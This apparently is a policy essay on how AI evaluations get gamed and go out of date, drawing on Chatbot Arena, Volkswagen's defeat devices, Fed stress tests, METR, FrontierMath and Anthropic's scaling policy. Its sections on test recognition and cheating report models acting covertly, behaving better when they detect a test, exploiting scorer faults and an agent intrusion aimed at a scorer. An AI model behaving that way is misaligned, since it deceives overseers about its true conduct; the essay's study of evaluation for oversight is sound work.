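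The 42% figure also assumes a very large bank of questions. In a bank of 2,000, any two samples of 1,000 share about half their questions, so the scores vary less. If the model answers exactly 88% of that bank acceptably, and always answers a given question the same way, 20 attempts give it only about a 7% chance of passing. But a company can more easily train a model on all the questions in a small bank.

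Training towards a known test is harder to measure, but researchers can look for it by writing new, similar questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,000 problems in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics set that the three safety institutes used. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size, though the leading models showed little sign of the problem. No regulator had attached consequences to GSM8K, and some of the gap may have been accidental, since public questions easily end up in training data. A gap between old and new questions therefore doesn't by itself show that anybody meant to cheat, or that a rule gave them a reason to.

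### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of repeated attempts in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and companies advertise a high rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for images.

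To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the gap. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning roughly 52% of votes. With the same margin of error, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true score on average. Companies normally enter versions that differ, which gives them a wider range of scores to choose from. Two variants of a larger model from the same researchers scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

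Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but they report its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The live entries are better evidence, though there were only four.

In the same paper, the researchers measured the effect of training towards the test by varying the share of a model's training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a question set built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Companies whose models appeared more often on the site collected more of this data. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models had received less than 30% between them.

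Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began investigating it after its model seemed to appear too rarely. That is a reason to check their claims about unfairness carefully, but it doesn't affect the result with identical copies.

The organisers accepted some of the criticism. They had tightened their policies earlier in April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released to the public. When the paper came out, they said they would change how often the site shows each model. But they rejected its main recommendation, to publish every private score permanently. They replied that they had disclosed private testing since March 2024, and that publishing scores for models nobody can use would make no sense.

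Tests can be gamed even when their questions are not fixed. Chatbot Arena's users write new prompts every day, so there is no list of questions to memorise, and no regulator was involved. Developers still had reason to make several attempts, because a single public score was commercially valuable.

### Evaluators who go easy

An evaluator can favour a company without changing any answers, by choosing a test on which the company's model is likely to do well or a lenient grader. Chatbot Arena's organisers affected results by giving some models more access than others. On their busiest days, some Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of the site's contests, while the start-up Reka never got above 3.3%. The organisers also quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although they listed only 47 as retired.

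*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same concern about private evaluators, which hide some or all of their testing process. Hiding the questions makes them harder to train on. But outsiders then have to trust the evaluator, and some firms that run private tests also sell training data to the companies they rank.

The best evidence on how much auditors' incentives matter comes from pollution control in India. Factories in the state of Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew the measurements might be repeated. Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, when true emissions were typically higher. Auditors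 in the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The measurements in Gujarat were standard and the limit was public, but the results were unreliable because of who chose and paid the auditor. That could corrupt an expert panel just as easily. AI evaluators also depend on developers for access. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review METR's post. METR (2026) says the review dealt with confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

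### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. This method can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it, and a remark doesn't always affect what the model does next.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule or withholds something its user would want to know. After the models were trained to avoid such actions, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the trained models also more often wrote about being tested. Ordinary training to improve their abilities also made them write about it more often.

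The researchers then altered the models' reasoning to see whether those remarks mattered. The models took covert actions less often when their reasoning described the situation as a test, and more often when it didn't. So some of the improvement probably came from models recognising the tests, and the published rates may understate how often models act covertly in ordinary use.

Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 5% of conversations it treats as real and 0.1% of those it treats as tests, and that it identifies 90% of tests. Evaluators will see misbehaviour in 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, of conversations. If the model treats all its real users as real, those users will see misbehaviour about eight times as often. Running more of the same tests would make the evaluators' estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

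Anthropic's system cards describe the same problem. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same month, reported that the model had commented on being tested in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. In February 2026, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research had found no serious misalignment in its early tests, but the model had so often mentioned being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further work. A question set would have given the model a good score for the same conversations, but Apollo's researchers had read enough of its reasoning to decide that the score would mean very little.

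Models can also get a high score by breaking the rules of a task, which affected METR's main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

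| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. If a rule had set a threshold at 24 hours, the company and the regulator could have agreed on everything the model did and still disagreed about whether it had crossed the threshold. A standard procedure could specify in advance how to score cheating, but it wouldn't establish which score is right. Counting an attempt that involved cheating as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, which METR can't be sure of, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR also thinks the wording of prompts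 and instructions affects how often models cheat, so two evaluators could honestly find different rates.

METR nevertheless found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and told METR about it. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less of it, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This is a serious difficulty for pass marks on behaviour, because an official who sees less cheating in the results can't tell whether the developer has fixed the problem or the model has become better at hiding it.

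In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### When it helps to announce a test

A company that knows a test's questions in advance can prepare for them and neglect everything else. An official can read a score easily whether or not the company had that knowledge, so the existence of gaming doesn't show that legible tests cause it. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear worked out when knowing the questions in advance does more harm than good. His subject was school tests, but he explains the idea with police and speeding drivers.

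Suppose police can patrol 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding past a patrol is $200. If drivers don't know where the patrols are, the expected fine is 10% of $200, or $20 a mile. A driver who gains $10 a mile from speeding will obey the limit on all 100 miles. If the police publish the locations, the same driver will slow down only for the 10 patrolled miles. The police should therefore keep the locations secret.

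A driver in a great hurry might gain $50 a mile by speeding. Secret patrols won't slow this driver, because the gain is higher than the expected fine. Publishing the patrol locations at least gets the driver to slow down for the 10 patrolled miles, where the fine would be certain.

In general, if m of N miles have patrols, the fine is K and the driver gains V a mile, then:

- if V is below K × m/N, secrecy works better
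- if V is between K × m/N and K, publishing works better
- if V is above K, neither works

Lazear concludes that teachers should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what a test will cover, because they would otherwise give up, and be vaguer with abler pupils, so that they study the whole subject.

For AI, the miles could be kinds of harmful request, and V the cost of making a model handle one of them safely. A large developer facing heavy fines can probably afford to cover all of them, so an unpredictable test should make it do more. A small developer might decide that the task was hopeless unless the regulator told it where to start. The regulator can also raise the penalty or test more often, either of which strengthens the case for secrecy. (Testing more often costs money, though.)

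Two of the assumptions in Lazear's model cause problems for AI tests. In his examples, good behaviour in the tested part has some value of its own. Drivers who slow down on a patrolled mile make that mile safer, and a pupil who learns only the announced topics has still learned something. But an AI model that has memorised the answers to 500 test questions is no safer as a result. The argument for publishing therefore applies much better to topics than to the questions themselves.

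Secret patrols also deter speeding only if drivers can't see them coming. Suppose the driver who gains $10 a mile by speeding can spot eight of the ten patrols in time. On the other 92 miles, the chance of meeting a hidden patrol is 2 in 92 and the expected fine is a little over $4 a mile, so the driver will speed on all of them. The driver will slow down for only eight miles, two fewer than if the police had published the list. Evaluation awareness could undermine a secret AI test in the same way. The regulator would give up the advantages of a public test, such as letting outsiders check it, and the model would still behave well mostly when it recognised the test.

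### Diesel cars

For decades, the EU approved new cars using the New European Driving Cycle, a standard laboratory test in which a car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, with its speed set for every second. Any laboratory could repeat the test, and every manufacturer knew exactly what it involved.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, estimated that new European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide in real driving than in the official test in 2001, and about 40% more by 2015. It attributed the increase mainly to manufacturers' growing use of loopholes in the test procedure, much of it legal. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), the economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee documented a sharp rise in this gaming during the years when European governments tied taxes and binding targets to the official figures. A similar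 pattern in AI, in which the gap between official and real results grew once consequences depended on the official ones, would support the claim that AI evaluations are gamed.

Nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, were worse. In 2014 the ICCT reported that diesel cars built to the EU's latest standard emitted, on average, about seven times the legal limit on the road. The year before, engineers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, had driven three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The ICCT had expected the American cars to be clean and had hoped to use them as an example for Europe.

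California's regulators followed up with their own tests, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software could recognise the laboratory test and run the emission controls fully only then. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Like Lazear's drivers who slow down only where police patrol, these cars ran cleanly only in the laboratory, which didn't improve the air on any road. The BMW's results also suggest that a manufacturer could afford to meet the limit on the road, which is when an unpredictable test should work best.

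Regulators responded by making the tests less predictable. The US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers it would add tests that it wouldn't describe beforehand. From September 2017, the EU required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory one. In the road test, a car carries portable emissions equipment during 90 to 120 minutes of town, country and motorway driving. The regulation limits temperature, altitude and driving style, but doesn't set the speed at each second. The first version allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because portable equipment is less accurate and real journeys vary.

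Diesel models approved under the road test have been much cleaner on the road than earlier ones, although manufacturers can still let cars emit more outside the test's permitted ranges. The EU kept a numerical limit that officials can enforce in court. Most of the improvement came from no longer telling manufacturers exactly how a tester would drive the car.

### Bank stress tests

American bank regulators have recently gone in the opposite direction. Each year the Federal Reserve writes a scenario for an imaginary recession and runs large banks' data through its own models to estimate how much each would lose. It uses the result to set how much capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) each bank must hold above the basic minimum.

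The test used to involve more judgement. From 2011 the Fed also assessed how well each bank planned for its own needs, and could restrict payments to shareholders if it found the planning poor. Banks called this subjective. In 2020 the Fed dropped that sanction, moved the assessment into ordinary supervision and tied capital requirements directly to the test's numerical result. Barr (2025), a Fed governor who opposes the latest changes, says in the speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that this limited how far the Fed could adjust a requirement to a particular bank's features. This is a fairly clear example of a regulator relying less on discretion and more on a number after companies objected, though bank examiners continued much of the same work in ordinary supervision.

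In December 2024, banking associations sued the Fed, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios and take public comments on them. American Banker reported that the Fed had been wary of this because the tests might become a worse guide to how banks would cope with unexpected shocks. But the Fed had expected the lawsuit, and shortly beforehand it announced that it would publish the models and invite comments. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed a formal process. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit. She said the programme had always had limited transparency, unreasonable year-to-year swings and no meaningful way to appeal.

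Barr (2025), the only Fed governor to vote against the proposal, predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. If many banks did so, they would share the same hidden weakness. He also expected banks to spend less on their own risk management. They would object only to the parts of the models that made them hold more capital, he predicted, so each round of comments would weaken the test a little. According to Barr, the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but didn't try to estimate by how much.

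Barr also pointed out that the Fed's changes to three of its models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 tests. That figure reflects changes in how the models work, not gaming. The Fed expected a fourth change to offset most of the increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

The Fed approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models. *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian news report (TNOnline), gives further details. The rules settle the models for the 2027 test. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and only the one that causes the larger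 loss will count, so a hedge against just one shock will be less useful. From 2028, capital requirements will depend on the average of two years' results. The Fed expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, without much change in the total.

Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted in February to keep existing capital requirements until 2027, so that it could use models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026) dissented again and, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called the frozen requirements an example of the stagnation he had predicted. He had earlier compared such stagnation to the official stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which became formulaic before the 2008 financial crisis and missed the companies' growing risks.

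Lazear's model gives some support to Barr. In it, drivers who don't know where the patrols are slow down on the whole road. Banks similarly complained that the older, less predictable test made them hold extra capital and pay shareholders less. Bowman and the banks considered this an unfair cost, while Barr thought it made banks safer. Both sides can agree on how banks respond to uncertainty and still disagree about whether a regulator should create it on purpose.

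The main reply to Barr is that the Fed still has examiners. A supervisor quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, said that regular examinations would let the Fed watch for changes in banks' portfolios and respond. That may work, but it relies on the kind of expert judgement that the published test was meant to make less important. Nobody can yet say who is right, because the Fed has not set requirements using models that went through the new process.

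AI regulators can learn more from the order of events than from the forecasts. The Fed tied capital requirements to the score, the banks objected to how the Fed calculated it, and, under threat of a lawsuit, the Fed promised to publish its models. Barr proposes setting capital requirements by fixed rules instead of the test. He argues that the Fed would then have no legal duty to publish the test and could change the scenarios freely. An AI regulator could likewise use unpredictable tests to decide where to investigate further, and base its final decision on something easier to defend.

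### Gaming an unpublished test

Banks were gaming the stress tests long before the Fed agreed to publish its models, as a supporter of published tests can point out. In the late 2010s, some banks bought cheap, short-term insurance against a deep recession like the one in the test. The insurance reduced their projected losses by billions of dollars, but would have become too expensive to renew once a real recession began. The Fed already published a good deal about its methods, and the banks didn't need the full models to game the test. According to Barr, supervisors eventually stopped the practice, which suggests that discretion helped to catch the gaming even if secrecy hadn't prevented it.

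*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 participants in a conference on AI safety, recommends keeping test materials secure and maintaining them over time to make gaming harder. This should help against a company that trains on the questions, but not against one that makes 20 attempts and reports one, or against an evaluator who depends on the company for business. A company facing a secret test with lenient experts may also find it easier to influence them than to improve the model.

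Unpublished testing arrangements can be difficult to uncover. Cohere's researchers learned about private testing on Chatbot Arena while talking to the organisers, then collected data from the site for three months to estimate how common it was. By contrast, a small university team exposed Volkswagen's emissions by testing three cars, because the legal limit was public and anyone could measure a car's exhaust. If the limit had depended on confidential expert judgement, the team could have reported high emissions but not that the cars were breaking the law.

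Keeping the exact questions secret makes a test harder to prepare for, but gaming is harder for outsiders to notice when the number of attempts, the marking rules or the evaluator's contract is also secret. A regulator can withhold the questions and still disclose the rest, as the EU did when it published the limit for its road test but not the exact drive.

No one can yet say whether published or unpublished tests are gamed more overall. Most of the known cases involve tests with a public limit or a public score, but those are also the tests that outsiders can check. An expert panel that was lenient with a company would leave much less evidence.

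## How tests and thresholds go out of date

Even a test that nobody games eventually stops being useful. Models may become too capable for it, its questions may leak into their training data, some questions may prove faulty, or the danger it was meant to measure may change. Regulators have very little influence on how fast models improve, but they can keep a test in official use long after it has stopped working.

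### How long a test lasts

A test has headroom if its hardest items are beyond the best current models. Where people can measure both in the same units, a rough formula is:

useful life = log₂(headroom) × doubling time

Headroom here is the highest level the test can measure divided by the best model's level. The doubling time is how long the best model's level takes to double.

METR's time horizon offers suitable units for estimating how long a test will stay useful. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks in research and software engineering. Suppose the best models can do one-hour tasks and a test's longest tasks take eight hours. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, so if the time horizon doubles every four months, the best models will be able to do the test's longest tasks after a year.

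The doubling time is uncertain. It was about seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated it at 89 days for the period since 2024, while later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are close to four months.

| Doubling time | Life of a test with eightfold headroom | Growth in task length over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 35 times |
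| 4 months | 12 months | 512 times |
| 89 days | 9 months | About 5,000 times |

METR's own tasks allow a check on the formula. When Kwa and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. METR now warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, which should take 16 months at the four-month rate or about 12 at the 89-day rate. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, 12 months after the paper, and could conclude only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours. Since METR had revised the tasks in January, the original set would probably have reached its limit sooner.

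The measurements had become shaky before they reached the ceiling. By January, METR had relatively few tasks left that the latest models couldn't do, so the upper end of each estimate depended on a handful of results. The newsletter Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the organisation described correcting a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A 20% correction takes an estimate of 12.5 hours down to 10. If a law had set a threshold at 11 hours, the model would have moved to the other side without attempting another task. (How METR scores cheating can move an estimate much further.)

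Specialists built these tasks and timed people on them, so expert work doesn't stop a test from going out of date. That work also gets harder to repeat. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, keeping the test useful for another year requires tasks eight times as long, and METR would have to pay people for eight times as many hours to time them. A contributor to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a discussion on LessWrong, also expects the results to become less valid, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. At some point, on this view, the measure won't be worth maintaining in its original form.

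### Three years to write a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it would double nine times in that period. A committee that began work when models could do one-hour tasks would publish its test when they could do 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work. If the committee wanted the test to last another year, it would need to include 4,096-hour tasks. One person would need about two years of full-time work to do one of them, so the committee could barely try the tasks out before its deadline.

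European standards bodies have also been slow. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which write most European standards, for standards to support the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline and moved much of the work into 2026. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. One of its main reasons was that companies would otherwise have to comply before the standards for doing so were ready. The postponement is now law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

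Some member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the duties, and companies had lobbied for more time, so late standards weren't the only cause of the delay. The missing standards mostly cover matters such as risk management, data quality and record-keeping, which don't go out of date every few months. The delay is therefore good evidence of how long standards take, but not of capability tests going out of date before officials adopt them.

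The useful-life formula applies much more to a standard's questions and pass marks than to its reporting rules. A requirement to disclose how many attempts a model had, or to keep full transcripts, works about as well for a model with a one-month time horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon. Because the EU Code emphasizes the "state of the art", companies can also replace an old test, which they could not do under a standard that listed the test's items.

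### Hard questions and faulty ones

FrontierMath Tier 4 was one of the hardest fixed tests ever written. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, collected 50 research-level problems from mathematicians, the hardest of which could take a specialist several days. When the test launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI reported a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, 14 months after the launch, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

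Epoch AI had meanwhile changed the test. A January 2026 note in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a marking error in one problem and a wording error in another, both of which had affected scores. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people had checked these, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) put the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7.

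Nineteen of the 50 hardest problems had been faulty for almost a year. If every fault had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62%. But the corrections explain very little of the overall rise to 97.6%, because the two or three problems that the best model solved at launch would still be only 5% to 7% of the corrected set.

Leaked answers don't seem to explain why FrontierMath went out of date either, at least up to GPT-5.4. OpenAI paid for the test and has 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should have done better on the 28. Epoch found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the other 20. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI has and 42% of those Epoch held back. Neither difference was statistically significant.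 The test apparently went out of date mostly because models got better at mathematics. No law depended on the test, so this would have happened with or without regulators.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from public code repositories, went out of date partly because some of the problems were faulty. OpenAI had helped to select them and stopped using them in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For 35.5% of the audited problems, the automatic tests required particular details of the solution and so rejected other correct ones. Another 18.8% had tests that checked for things the problem description didn't specify.

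That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. Faults like these have little effect on comparisons while models are weak. If a model fails 300 of the 500 problems, the faulty ones can account for at most 27% of its failures. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, so it failed about 95 problems, and the faulty ones could account for as much as 86% of those failures. A test can therefore seem to leave room for improvement when most of the remaining failures are marking errors.

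OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix for some of the problems. This makes the faults worse, because if a test rejects every correct solution except the original, a model that remembers the original passes and a better programmer may fail. OpenAI recommended switching to another set, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that set too, and its *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

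Standardisation makes leaks worse because more organisations need copies of an official test set, the items stay fixed for longer, and companies gain more from training on them. The effect of standardisation on faulty items is less clear. Someone is more likely to pay six engineers to read each problem if the test is widely used. However, Epoch could correct a question as soon as it found the mistake, while a regulator that had written the first version into law might need an amendment. Any company close to the pass mark would also have a stake in the correction.

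Even a small share of faulty tasks would matter to an official who wants high reliability. METR's usual time horizons are for a 50% success rate, but someone relying on a model to handle a dangerous process safely might want to know what it completes 99% of the time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks kept every model's score at 98%, METR would have to estimate every model's 99% time horizon as zero.

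A newer test avoids some of these problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still unsettled in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. When the test began, there was no answer key to leak or get wrong, although someone could have mistranslated a conjecture into Lean. The items are fixed and a full run costs at most about $20,000, so another team could repeat it. Nobody can use the formula to predict how long the test will last, because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is.

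### When the danger changes

A test can also go out of date while its questions remain difficult and correct. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs (Anthropic, 2026). Models can now browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions. A good test of what a chatbot will tell a user gives little information about what an agent might do by itself.

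Anthropic's thresholds have changed for similar reasons. Its first policy called for stronger protections if a model had a certain level of ability to survive and copy itself without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this level of ability didn't require them, and made it a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing and preparation. In May 2026 it rewrote its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The February wording covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers models that could replace scarce specialists in work on weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

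A test can also go out of date, less obviously, when the alternatives to a model improve. Without a fixed baseline, a new model's measured help can shrink for that reason alone. Each model might add little to the last one while all of them together put a weapon within reach of many more people. In a footnote to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023 when judging whether a team would otherwise have needed a specialist. An official standard could usefully fix such a baseline, but it would do harm if it also fixed assumptions about attackers that specialists had since abandoned. A formal amendment would take longer than Anthropic's revisions have. The company published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last four and a half months.

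### From tests to judgement at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is voluntary and was originally built on if-then commitments. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The early version relied on tests specified in advance and run at least every three months. It also set the share of computing power that Anthropic would use for elicitation.

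Anthropic gave up much of that detail in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that predefined tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that the company's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Staff would now have to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on specified tests. Anthropic also extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and over work on better methods.

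That is unusually direct testimony that a fixed testing duty can displace other evaluation work. But Anthropic imposed the duty on itself, so the testimony shows how a rule can have this effect on a company's staff, not that a regulator has caused it. Anthropic also reported that it had fallen short of the old rule by finishing one round of tests three days late, because the extra time improved its elicitation.

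Tests then stopped being able to rule out dangers. A rule-out test is one that any dangerous model should pass, so failing it is good evidence of safety. Passing is much weaker evidence of danger, because a model may be able to do the test's tasks but not everything else the danger requires. Once every new model passes, evaluators lose that evidence of safety without learning for certain whether the models are dangerous.

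This happened first with biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. By February 2026, Anthropic wrote, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, but those results weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either. It had supported a large, more realistic laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

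The tests of whether a model could automate AI research failed in much the same way. The relevant threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in gu-log's blog post *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), the model had saturated most of the automated evaluations, so they no longer helped rule out the next level of autonomy. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, reports that the model made a program 427 times faster on one task using an experimental set-up, while Anthropic had set the mark at 100 times faster.

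Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that this conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. These staff were probably a better guide than any benchmark to what the model could do in their jobs, but they worked for the company that would face the consequences of a different answer.

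Anthropic acknowledged that such assessments were more subjective than it would like. When it released Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than that one, to the standard required of models that cross the threshold. In the report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions is "very low but not negligible". Less depended on the survey because Anthropic did this additional work whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

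Version 3.0 of the RSP, from February 2026, made written argument the general method. It still describes thresholds in words, but Anthropic states that it can't specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. In its explanation of the new version, Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluation isn't developed enough to give "dispositive answers". Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and acknowledges that people may disagree about what a good argument is. It also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model capable of dramatically speeding up research and the public version leaves out important information.

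The threshold for automating AI research has since become even harder to test directly. Under version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it reached if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible reason. An evaluator could collect evidence on both conditions, but no set of questions would test either one directly.

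While governments were writing guides to automated benchmarks, one of the most closely watched companies was relying less on benchmarks and more on judgement, mainly because the benchmarks had stopped being informative. Displacement would have predicted the opposite. The company's evaluations are now more probing in some ways, but an official who doubts them has less to check.

### Whether Anthropic dropped a binding line

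The February rewrite also removed what many readers took as a promise to pause. Earlier versions described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when the company has a clear lead over its competitors or when all its competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

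The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke important promises that others had relied on. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who had insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear, and Oliver Habryka, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka still thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he says the company should never have published it and should answer for breaking it.

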